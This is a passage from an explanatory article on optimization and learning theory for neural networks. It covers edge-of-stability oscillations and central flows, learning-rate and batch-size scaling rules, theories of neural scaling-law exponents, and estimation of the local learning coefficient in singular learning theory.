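The first term is the ordinary slope. The second changes sign whenever x does, and it drives the oscillation. The third contains x², which is never negative, so it pushes towards lower sharpness at every step. A simple example is the loss L = ½sx², where s is a second weight. Its curvature along x is s, and its slope with respect to s is ½x², so gradient descent lowers s whenever x isn't zero.

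Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. The oscillation and the sharpness then follow two linked equations:

xₜ₊₁ ≈ −(1 + ηy) xₜ

yₜ₊₁ ≈ yₜ + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α is the strength of progressive sharpening and β is the squared length of ∇S. With η = 0.02, α = 50 and β = 1,000,000, the sharpness rises by 1 per step while the oscillation is tiny. An oscillation of size 0.01 exactly cancels this rise, and one of size 0.02 makes the sharpness fall by 3 per step. Once the sharpness is below 2/η = 100, the oscillation shrinks and the sharpness starts rising again. In directions other than the oscillating one, the weights move almost as if gradient descent were minimizing the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η.

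Damian and colleagues tested the full version of these equations on a three-layer fully connected network and a three-layer convolutional network, both trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They also tested it on a two-layer transformer trained to classify sentences by sentiment. The equations accurately predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path. This is better evidence than only explaining the hovering, because the equations also predict the size and timing of each swing. But they cover only one unstable direction, and some runs, especially those with logistic loss, needed a corrected version. The theory also assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it.

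The 2026 paper *The Origin of Edge of Stability* addresses the narrower question of where the threshold comes from. It derives the gradient descent update from a function of two consecutive points on the path. Subtracting the condition at one step from the condition at the next gives a recurrence that becomes unstable at 2/η.

### The central flow

As training continues, more directions usually reach the limit. Their oscillations interact and can become chaotic, so nobody can predict each one for long. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, predicted the time-averaged path instead.

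Averaged over a short stretch of training, x is zero but x² is not. Writing σ² for the average of x², the averaged path with one unstable direction follows

dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ² ∇S(w)]

Only σ² = 2α/β holds the sharpness at 2/η. In the example above, σ² is 0.0001, which gives an oscillation of 0.01, the size at which the two forces balanced. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation describes gradient flow, which is training with infinitely small steps. When several directions are unstable, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ². Three requirements determine this matrix: no curvature may exceed 2/η, only directions whose curvature equals 2/η may oscillate, and the matrix must be a valid covariance matrix.

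The equation also predicts the average training loss, which is the loss on the central path plus the total variance of the oscillations divided by η. In the example, the oscillation adds 0.0001/0.02 = 0.005 to the loss.

Cohen and colleagues didn't fit any constants to the loss curves, but they took the cap at 2/η from the earlier experiments and derived the equation informally, so the evidence for the equation is how well it matches real runs. They tested gradient descent, RMSProp (Adam without momentum) and a simplified RMSProp with one step size for all weights. The networks were a convolutional network, a 20-layer residual network, three kinds of sequence model and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. The image networks trained on 1,000 pictures from four CIFAR-10 classes, and the sequence models learned to sort eight numbers. They ran each optimizer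 for 10 to 15 ordinary steps, then ran it and the flow side by side from the same weights.

In the vision transformer, trained at a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 around step 2,900, and a second direction reached it around step 3,600. The real weights stayed close to the central flow but moved far from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the variance of the oscillations in each unstable direction, although the oscillations looked erratic. In the other networks, it generally matched the smoothed loss, the network's outputs and the weights.

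The match was worse under several conditions:

- Higher learning rates made the error grow faster. At very high rates the real optimizer sometimes diverged in the middle of training, which the flow never does.
- Cross-entropy loss gave larger errors than squared loss, because large spikes and higher-order terms were more common.
- ReLU and other non-smooth components often broke the approximation, so the main tests used smooth ones.
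- For RMSProp, the flow ended up somewhat farther from the real weights than for gradient descent.

Computing the flow takes far more computation than the training run it predicts. Each small step requires finding the sharpest directions and calculating a third derivative for every pair of them, including each direction with itself. That is 6 derivatives for three unstable directions and 55 for ten. The researchers took four small steps for each training step, so they could test only small networks on small datasets. They expect the flow to hold at larger scale, since the edge of stability looks the same there, but this is an extrapolation.

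### What the flow reveals about adaptive optimizers

The flow is more useful for explaining optimizers than for replacing training runs. The simplified RMSProp divides the learning rate by a running measure of recent gradient size. At the edge of stability, oscillations enlarge the gradient until the actual step size settles at 2/S, the largest stable step at the current sharpness S. The learning rate then affects the step size only indirectly, by controlling how strongly the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, where 2/S is larger.

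The theory therefore predicts that a higher learning rate will often slow training at first and speed it up later, once the network has reached flatter regions and can take longer steps. Cohen and colleagues checked the mechanism by removing the sharpness penalty from the flow. Without it, the flow moved into sharper regions and lowered the loss more slowly over the long run, for both the simplified optimizer and RMSProp.

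None of this yet covers the usual way of training large models, because the flow leaves out momentum and random batches. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that with small batches, the sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value, let alone one that can be predicted from the hyperparameters. Larger learning rates and smaller batches lead to lower sharpness. But because the batches are random, it isn't clear that SGD oscillates around any single smooth path.

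### How the learning rate should follow the batch size

For small batches, theorists use a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes a path driven by a steady force and random kicks. For SGD it is

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(η/B) · C^½ dW

where B is the batch size, C is the covariance of the gradients of individual examples, and dW stands for the random kicks. The learning rate and the batch size enter only through η/B, so multiplying both by four leaves the equation unchanged. This is the linear scaling rule: raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, and train for the same number of passes through the data. Practitioners had already found the rule by experiment. An early theoretical analysis had even suggested a square root for SGD, and the SDE corrected it.

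Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* that the learning rate η should grow as the square root of the batch size B for RMSProp and Adam. These optimizers divide each step by the recent gradient size, which is roughly proportional to 1/√B when noise dominates the gradient. A larger batch therefore lengthens the part of the step that follows the true slope, even if η is fixed. Over k steps, the steady movement is proportional to kη√B and the variance of the random movement to kη². Both stay the same if η grows as √B and k falls as 1/B.

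The table works this out for a single weight whose average gradient is 0.001, while the gradients of individual examples vary with a standard deviation of 1:

| | SGD, batch 256 | SGD, batch 1,024 | RMSProp, batch 256 | RMSProp, batch 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Steps | 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Steady movement | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Variance of random movement | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

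Malladi and colleagues proved that their SDEs approximate the real optimizers when the steps are small, and reported that experiments on images and language supported the square-root rule. Simulations of the SDE came close to the real optimizers' test accuracy. A square-root rule was already in use for LAMB, a relative of Adam, so the derivation partly explained a known result. Lingle's sweeps fit the rule, but they are a weak test. He changed the batch size by factors of four, and for changes of that size the square-root and linear rules differ by only a factor of two, which is less than the spacing of his grid.

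Later theory is more cautious about the derivation. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) objects that the RMSProp rule leaves the equation unchanged but alters the starting value of one of its variables, which changes the process as a whole. It argues that the rule seems valid only near convergence, and proposes deriving a rule by choosing a quantity to preserve, such as the final loss level. For SGD, this approach gives the linear rule again. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) heuristically derives a range of possible rules. The square-root rule is at one end. The rule at the other end keeps the squared average gradient in the optimizer's step-size adjustment, a term that the noise-dominated derivation drops.

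### When larger batches stop helping

These rules have to fail when the batch is large enough, because the noise shrinks as 1/√B. Malladi and colleagues show that no SDE can approximate RMSProp when the noise is much smaller than the average gradient. For SGD, the SDE becomes gradient flow at full batch, and gradient flow predicts the path poorly at the edge of stability. As a rough illustration, the linear rule raises a learning rate of 0.1 at batch size 256 to 3.2 at 8,192, which lowers the stability limit 2/η from 20 to about 0.6. The VGG network above had a sharpness of 6.3 before training started, which is already well over that limit.

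*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) predicts a critical batch size. Up to that size, a larger batch shortens training with little extra computation, and beyond it the extra examples are mostly wasted. The paper estimates this size from the gradient noise scale, which in its simplest form is the variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For the single weight in the table, this is 1/0.001², or a million examples, the batch size at which the noise is as large as the average gradient.

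The researchers compared these estimates with the critical batch sizes they measured by carefully tuning full training runs at many batch sizes. The measured values ranged from 20, for a small network that compressed pictures of house numbers, to over 10 million. The noise scale predicted them to within about a factor of 10. An error that large could waste most of the computing budget for a single task, but it is small compared with the 500,000-fold range across tasks.

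However, the noise scale can change a lot during a run, so a measurement from the first few steps could give the wrong batch size for the rest. The paper's comparison therefore uses the average over a whole run. The noise scale also depends on the learning rate, although well-tuned runs give consistent values.

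## Can theory predict how fast the loss falls as models and data grow?

Developers planning a larger training run predict its loss from power laws fitted to smaller runs. They can extend a fitted curve this way without explaining why it has that shape. Deriving the curve's exponent from the data or the network is much harder, and theorists have only recently begun to do it for language models.

### What an exponent implies

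In the power law from the opening section, L = L∞ + A·N^(−α), a tenfold increase in N multiplies the gap above the floor L∞ by 10^(−α):

| Exponent | Gap left after a tenfold increase | Increase that halves the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 72% | 141 times |
| 1/6 | 68% | 64 times |
| 1/3 | 46% | 8 times |
| 1/2 | 32% | 4 times |
| 1 | 10% | 2 times |

For a realistic case, take a fit by Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. They reanalysed 240 training runs published by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, and got

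L = 1.82 + 478/N^0.347 + 2,144/D^0.367

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 10 billion weights and 200 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.82 + 0.16 + 0.15 = 2.13. Ten times as much data cuts the last term to 0.07 and the loss to 2.04. The loss falls by only 4%, although the part caused by limited data falls by 57%.

### The fits of 2020 and 2022

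Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that the loss of language models fell as a power law over many orders of magnitude. Their formula was

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α/β) + D_c/D]^β

with fitted constants N_c and D_c and exponents α ≈ 0.076 and β ≈ 0.095. It has no floor. It also implied that, as the compute C grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27.

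Hoffmann and colleagues replaced this with L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the form used in the example above, and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule calls for a model 5.4 times larger and 1.9 times the data, while Hoffmann's rule calls for 3.2 times as much of both.

Much of the disagreement came from how the two groups counted weights. Barkeshli and colleagues recovered both answers from the same set of two-layer transformers. When they counted the embedding weights, the best model size and the best amount of data grew at nearly the same rate. When they excluded those weights, the best model size grew as C^0.74, close to Kaplan's figure, though the exponent for data matched less well (0.39, compared with Kaplan's 0.27).

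Embeddings make up a larger share of small models, so leaving them out of the parameter count understates the size of small models more than that of large ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works out that if the recorded size grows as N^s, where N is the true size, the fitted size exponent is α/s instead of α. If the true exponents for model size and data are both 0.35 and s = 1.5, the fitted size exponent drops to 0.23, and the recommended model size grows with compute C as C^0.6 instead of C^0.5.

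Leaving out the floor distorts the exponent even more. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted six models from Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text, and the exponent nearly halved when they left out the floor. So the low exponents of 2020 can't be compared with later ones.

Hoffmann's formula uses the same data exponent for every model size. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each size, the squared error fell to about a sixth, and the data exponent ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.6. Adding constants always improves a fit, but a spread that wide suggests that the data exponent isn't a single number. One common way to find the best model size is to train models of several sizes with equal compute and fit a parabola to their losses. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this method is biased even on noise-free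 artificial data. For Meta's Llama 3, they estimate that the bias would lead to too small a model and waste about $1.4 million of compute (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million).

### How far the curves reach

OpenAI claimed in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It published the comparison after training and kept the model's size and compute secret, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

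Open models allow a better test. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to the five smallest Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and extrapolated to models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. A power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the largest model. Adding a floor cut the average error on LAMBADA, the last-word test, from 22.0% to 5.9%, but only from 22.1% to 10.2% for models trained on text without duplicates. The same paper also fitted curves to Hoffmann's runs with up to 4 billion weights and predicted the larger runs. A quadratic surface in the logarithms of size and data predicted them better than a power law, with an average error of 0.8% instead of 1.3%.

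Those tests held back runs that already existed. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to particle-physics models trained with up to 3×10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, then trained five more models. Their measured losses differed from the predictions by 0.26% on average and by at most 0.66%. Marin, an open project that trains language models, also published its forecast before training. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports a forecast loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion weights, 16 billion of them active for each token. The measured loss was lower, which is good for the model but is still a forecasting error.

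A fitted exponent is never exact, and the resulting error in the prediction grows with the distance extrapolated. If the exponent is off by 0.02, the predicted gap is off by a factor of 1.1 at 100 times the compute and 1.2 at 10,000 times. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that uncertainty about the floor adds to this error, and that a change of optimizer or data can change the curve itself. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that power laws appear in models of only a few million weights if researchers tune the models rigorously, but it advises care in extrapolating those power laws.

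Predicting abilities seems harder than predicting loss. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports forecasts of how often the largest Pythia model would solve benchmark problems. The forecasts were useful only when the fit included models trained with at least about 1% of the largest model's compute.

### Four proposed sources of the exponent

None of these forecasts explains why the loss follows a power law. One proposed explanation is the dimension of the data. Images or sentences may vary in only d independent ways, even if each contains thousands of numbers. A network that approximates a smooth function with N flat pieces spaces them about N^(−1/d) apart. The error of a flat piece grows as the square of the spacing, so the squared error falls as

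L ∝ N^(−4/d)

Sharma and Kaplan proposed this formula in 2020 and reported that it held in teacher–student experiments, where they could control the dimension. It is hard to test on language. A size exponent of 0.35 implies that d is about 12, but Kaplan's 0.076, fitted without a floor on the loss, implies about 53. Barkeshli and colleagues object that text consists of separate tokens and has no obvious smooth surface whose dimension one could measure.

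A kernel's spectrum gives a more precise rule. Suppose the kernel's eigenvalues fall as i^(−a) and the target's squared coefficients as i^(−b), with b above 1. With n noise-free examples, the eigenvalue formula says that the model learns roughly the first n components, and the remaining error falls as n^(−s), where

s = min(b − 1, 2a)

With a = 1 and b = 1.5, s is 0.5. IAIFI, an American institute for physics and AI, summarizes a related model in which the loss follows a power law in both data and model size when the data have a power-law structure. In that model, data and model size should grow in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The theory gives accurate curves for kernel regression, but it doesn't yield an exponent for a language model, because its features change during training.

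The third proposal is a long tail of separate skills, which Michaud and colleagues put forward in 2023. A network learns skills in order of how often the text requires them, and the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)). After the first n skills, the remaining loss is the sum of the rest, which falls as n^(−α). If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of weights, the size exponent is α. The data exponent is smaller, because each skill needs some minimum number of examples, so D tokens suffice for only about D^(1/(1+α)) skills:

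data exponent = α/(1 + α)

If the size exponent is 0.35, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.26. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.28, but refits of their runs give 0.37. The theory predicts one exponent from the other here. Predicting the size exponent itself would require counting the skills in real text, and there is no agreed way to do that.

Word frequencies are easier to count. They follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word appears about 1/k as often as the most common one. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) lists the assumptions that lead from this law to a power law for the loss, but leaves the exponents' numerical values to future work. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives how the loss depends on width, vocabulary size and the Zipf exponent. Its curves closely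 match experiments on two text collections, but the model predicts each token from only the previous one and uses frozen random embeddings.

The fourth proposal is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap and interfere. The average squared overlap of two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, and the loss from interference falls at the same rate. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine this with two other terms:

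L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

Here m is the width and ℓ the depth. The depth term comes from layers averaging out each other's errors. The data term arises because softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, shrinks the gradients as the predictions become more confident. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ weights, so doubling both width and depth gives eight times the weights and halves the width and depth terms, which makes the size exponent 1/3. Splitting extra compute evenly between size and data gives a compute exponent of 1/6.

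Barkeshli and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's runs and got exponents of 0.35 for size, 0.37 for data and between 0.16 and 0.18 for compute, which are close to the theoretical values. Liu and Gore also found that their formula fits Pythia and a third model family, but they fixed the exponents at the theoretical values, fitted the coefficients, and left out Hoffmann runs with too little training. Exponents near 1/3 were also well known by then, so this is an after-the-fact fit. Liu and Gore say the hypothesis that these exponents are the same for all such models needs more testing.

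### Power laws from data without any

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the exponent comes from power laws in the data by removing them. They drew a random graph of about 8,000 tokens and 50,000 links, and generated sequences by hopping from each token to a random neighbour. Neither the graph nor the sequences contained a power law, but when two-layer transformers were trained on the sequences, the loss still followed one. A power law fitted the results much better than an exponential, with a squared error about 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for data. The transformers' data exponent was 0.75, so their loss fell more slowly with data than it would for a program that counted which token follows which, whose exponent would be 1.

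They then moved step by step towards real language. All the models in the table have two layers:

| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk on the graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text in which each token depends only on the previous one | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
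| Real web text | 0.35 | 0.51 |

So the loss can follow a power law even when the data don't, but the data do affect the exponent. The second and third rows used the same vocabulary and training settings, yet the size exponent nearly halved between them. That is hard to explain if the exponents don't depend on the data. Liu and Gore could reply that their exponents apply only to large, well-trained models that learn sharply peaked distributions.

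The training recipe may also matter. The last row used the standard parameterization, while the others used muP. On real text under muP, the size exponent rose to about 0.5. Barkeshli and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the runs also differed in batch size and context length.

### An exponent from the statistics of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, come closest to a real prediction. Their argument concerns how far back a model can usefully look. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, the random noise in such correlations is about 1/√P, so the correlations stand out from the noise only up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). Meanwhile, knowing the previous n tokens reduces the uncertainty about the next one, and the remaining reducible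 part falls as n^(−γ). If the model quickly learns to use everything within its reach, the gap in loss falls as

P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the measured values are β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325. With these values, ten times as much data extends the reach 3.7 times and leaves 65% of the gap, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, β = 0.94 and γ = 0.265 give an exponent of 0.141.

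They tested these values by training GPT-2-style and Llama-style transformers on increasing amounts of each text, with enough weights and compute that only data limited the loss. The measured slopes matched the predictions within the margins of error, except towards the end of the TinyStories curve. As a stricter test, they examined the loss for each context length n separately. After rescaling with the same β and γ, the curves for different n fell onto a single curve.

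However, the prediction depends on a trained model as well as the text. Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ from the model trained on the most data, which came from the same set of runs as the learning curves they were predicting. Other architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. In WikiText, the correlations fall in two stages, and the prediction used only the first. The usable context reached a few tens of tokens, whereas current models work with more than 100,000.

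Their rescaling also doesn't subtract a floor from the loss. The floor changed the exponents for Pythia a lot, so 0.141 and 0.185 may not be comparable with the values near 1/3 from Hoffmann's runs.

### Can any theory predict the exponents yet?

Simon and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no framework could robustly predict the exponents in advance from the data and the architecture across realistic settings, though they cited the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as progress. That judgement still holds. The text-statistics theory predicts only the data exponent, for two small collections. Liu and Gore's fixed exponents match larger models, but they were proposed after the measurements, and the coefficients still have to be fitted.

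An experiment could also settle a disagreement between the two theories. Cagnetta and colleagues predict that two large text collections with clearly different β and γ will give different data exponents. Liu and Gore predict an exponent of 1/3 for both, provided that the models are large and are trained on each example only once.

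## What does singular learning theory measure during training?

Scaling laws describe an average over many skills, so they can't be used to predict when a network will acquire a particular one. Researchers use singular learning theory to look for such changes by measuring how complex the network's current solution is. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian statistics, in which a learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights instead of choosing one. It suits neural networks because it allows different weights to give the same function.

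### Why counting weights fails

Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by its number of parameters, d. The model f(x) = a·b·x has two, but only their product matters, so the pairs (1, 2) and (4, 0.5) both give 2x. Statisticians call such a model singular. In a regular model, different weights always give different functions, and every small change in the weights measurably changes the predictions.

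Double descent showed that the number of weights is a poor guide to error on new data. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) cites a proof that a two-layer network with 2n + k weights can fit any labels, even random ones, on n points with k inputs each, so a limit on error based on the number of weights is useless for such a network.

In a singular model, the best weights usually form a curve or surface of constant loss. The theory therefore measures the volume of low-loss weights around them.

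### The learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of weight space in which the loss is within ε of its minimum. Here the loss is the average over all possible data, not just the training set. Watanabe showed that, as ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. A small λ means that many weights remain nearly optimal even when the permitted gap is tiny. In a regular model λ is d/2, and in a singular one it can be much lower.

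For weights between −1 and 1, three losses show the possibilities:

- The loss w² stays below ε when w is within √ε of zero, so λ = 1/2.
- The loss w⁴ stays below ε when w is within ε^(1/4) of zero, so λ = 1/4.
- The loss (w₁w₂)² is zero wherever either weight is zero, so the near-optimal region is a cross along the two axes. It fills a share √ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)) of the square. Hence λ = 1/2, and the logarithm gives m = 2.

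The table adds an ordinary two-weight bowl for comparison:

| Loss | λ | Share of weights within ε = 10⁻⁴ | Share within ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 10% | 1% |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |
| (w₁w₂)² | 1/2, with a logarithm | 5.6% | 0.1% |

When the loss is a product of even powers, λ is one divided by the largest power, so w₁²w₂⁴ gives 1/4. Other losses need a change of coordinates to turn them into such products, and for most networks this is intractable. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finishes, but it handles only polynomials in two variables.

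The coefficient also depends on what the network has to learn. For a linear network with two 100 × 100 weight matrices (20,000 weights), a formula that Miki Aoyagi published in 2024 gives a λ of 3,750 if the correct output is always zero, about 4,688 if the target map has rank 50 (it uses 50 independent directions of the input), and 5,000 if it has full rank. Half the number of weights is 10,000 in every case. A single 100 × 100 matrix can compute the same functions, and its λ is always 5,000.

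One advantage of λ over sharpness is that it stays the same under any smooth and reversible change of coordinates. For example, the loss (ab − 1)² is zero at the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), which compute the same function. The sharpness is 4 at the first point and 200 at the second, but λ is 1/2 at both.

A low λ means that a solution is simple for the particular model, not necessarily in the ordinary sense. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a one-weight model that blends a simple function f₁ with a random lookup table f₂, as w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂. The lookup table has a lower λ (1/16) than the simple function (1/2).

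### The free-energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior φ, which spreads probability over the weights, and then favours the weights that predict the data well. Its free energy after n examples is

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

where Lₙ is the average loss on those examples. A lower free energy means that the model, prior included, predicted the data better. Watanabe proved that for large n

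Fₙ ≈ n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n

where w₀ is a best setting of the weights. (A smaller correction, −(m − 1) log log n, applies when the multiplicity exceeds 1.) The second term follows from the volume law. After n examples, weights whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum have lost almost all their probability. The remaining share is about n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ·log n.

The same formula applies to a single region of weight space, and the learner's probability for a region is proportional to exp(−F). Suppose that one region holds a simple solution with a loss of 0.51 and λ = 5, and another holds a complex solution with a loss of 0.50 and λ = 15:

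| Examples n | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 544.5 | 603.6 | Simple |
| 5,000 | 2,592.6 | 2,627.8 | Simple |
| 9,118 | 4,695.8 | 4,695.8 | Neither |
| 20,000 | 10,249.5 | 10,148.6 | Complex |

The accuracy advantage grows in proportion to n, but the penalty for complexity grows only as log n, so the complex, better-fitting solution eventually becomes more probable. The crossover comes where n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, here 10/0.01 = 1,000. The switch is abrupt, with odds of about 100 to 1 for the simple solution at 8,600 examples and about 100 to 1 for the complex one at 9,640. Its exact location is less certain, because the formula leaves out constants. If these constants differed by 5 between the regions, the crossover would move by about 560 examples.

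Watanabe's theory also predicts that the learner's expected error on new data exceeds the minimum by about λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. With λ = 15 and n = 10,000, the excess is about 0.0015.

### Measuring complexity at one point

Watanabe's original coefficient describes the whole weight space, but a training run has only one set of weights at a time. Lau and colleagues defined the local learning coefficient (LLC) by the same volume law, restricted to a small ball around a particular setting w*. It assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss. Their estimator measures how much the loss rises when the weights wander near w*:

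λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) over nearby weights − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n

The nearby weights come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start at the trained weights w* and record the loss.
2. Take many steps of the form Δw = (ε/2)·[−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise, where ∇L comes from a random batch and the noise has variance ε. The first term pulls towards lower loss, the second pulls back towards w*, and the noise keeps the weights moving.
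3. Discard the early steps, before the loss has levelled off, and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the starting loss and multiply by nβ.

With n = 10,000, nβ is about 1,086. For the loss w², sampling without the pull towards w* gives an average excess loss of 0.00046, and multiplying by nβ gives an estimate of 0.5. For w⁴, the average is 0.00023 and the estimate is 0.25. For (w₁w₂)², whose minima form a cross, exact integration over the square gives 0.39 at 10,000 examples and 0.42 at a million. Both are below the true value of 0.5 because the logarithmic correction shrinks very slowly as n grows. The estimator is guaranteed to be correct on average only as n goes to infinity.

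The pull towards w* is another difference between theory and practice. The theorems exclude all weights outside a ball, whereas the pull only makes distant weights unlikely. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the two versions give the same coefficient under certain conditions on γ, but they haven't proved it.

### Settings that need tuning

The most important setting is the step size ε. If it is too small, the weights don't move far enough during the run and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the calculation becomes unstable and the estimate is too high or not a number. Larger networks usually need smaller steps and therefore more of them. Lau and colleagues used 10,000 steps at ε = 5×10⁻⁷ for linear networks with about a thousand weights, and 50,000 steps at 2×10⁻⁸ for those with 100 million. They discarded the first 90% of each run. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory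 to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes that differ by a factor of 300 across five small experiments.

The strength γ of the pull also affects the estimate. If the pull is too weak, the weights can drift to a place with lower loss than w*, which gives a negative estimate. A pull that is too strong can outweigh the loss and make the estimate insensitive to the shape of the landscape.

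Researchers often choose a β other than 1/log n because sampling then behaves better, but this changes what they measure. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) describe β as setting the resolution of the estimate. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the estimate is insensitive to weak patterns in the data, so the LLC of a language model describes how the model handles a simplified version of its text. This may also explain why estimates remain stable even when the weights are not at a true minimum, which the definition requires them to be.

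### Checks against known values

The true LLC is unknown for most networks, but Aoyagi's formula gives it exactly for deep linear networks. Lau and colleagues generated more than 500 of these networks, with roughly a thousand to 100 million weights, and compared LLC estimates with the exact values. The estimates tracked the exact values across this range, including when the weights came from 50,000 steps of SGD instead of the known solution.

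Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, also tested small ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 20 units. The exact local learning coefficient of these networks is unknown, so they compared their estimates with those from an older, slower sampling method that computes the gradient on the full dataset. The two methods agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

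Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the optimal weights, but these linear tests used randomly chosen optimal weights, whose LLC could have been higher. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) removed this ambiguity by constructing optimal weights whose exact LLC they could calculate. Some had the lowest possible LLC, in networks of up to about 100 million weights. Others were typical optimal weights, but only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights, because calculating their exact LLC in larger networks took too much computation.

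In this test, SGLD, the standard method, was accurate at typical points but consistently underestimated the LLC at the points where it was lowest. In the main comparison, on networks with about 10 million weights, the step sizes that made its average error close to zero also made a significant fraction of its runs diverge. A variant that adjusts the step for each weight, as RMSProp does, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks by LLC more reliably, but it overestimated the LLC at typical points.

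The variant's failures are also easier to notice. When the step size was too large in a four-layer language model whose LLC is unknown, the variant returned an error, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number. Hitchcock and Hoogland also show that the usual proofs that SGLD samples correctly rest on assumptions that deep linear networks violate. No theory yet explains why the estimator works on those networks, and there are no exact values to check it against on deep nonlinear networks.

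For this reason, researchers mostly compare LLC estimates between similar networks, or between moments in one run. Lau and colleagues compared them across training settings for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, using five seeds per setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave a lower LLC and a higher test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero. This fits the theory's link between low complexity and good generalization, but the theory didn't predict any of the numbers.

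### What the theory predicts about stages

As a Bayesian learner sees more data, it should move through a series of solutions, each with a lower loss and a higher λ than the last. Loss and λ should hardly change between these transitions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses the free-energy formula to explain why changes in λ can reveal the transitions.

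Under the formula, the preferred solution can't switch to one with a lower λ as n grows, because the weight on accuracy relative to complexity, n/log n, only increases. If the LLC falls during training while the loss stays level, the learner must have started in a solution that wasn't the preferred one and found a better one late. The formula doesn't predict how long that search takes, and using it to predict when a switch will happen requires already knowing the loss and λ of both solutions.

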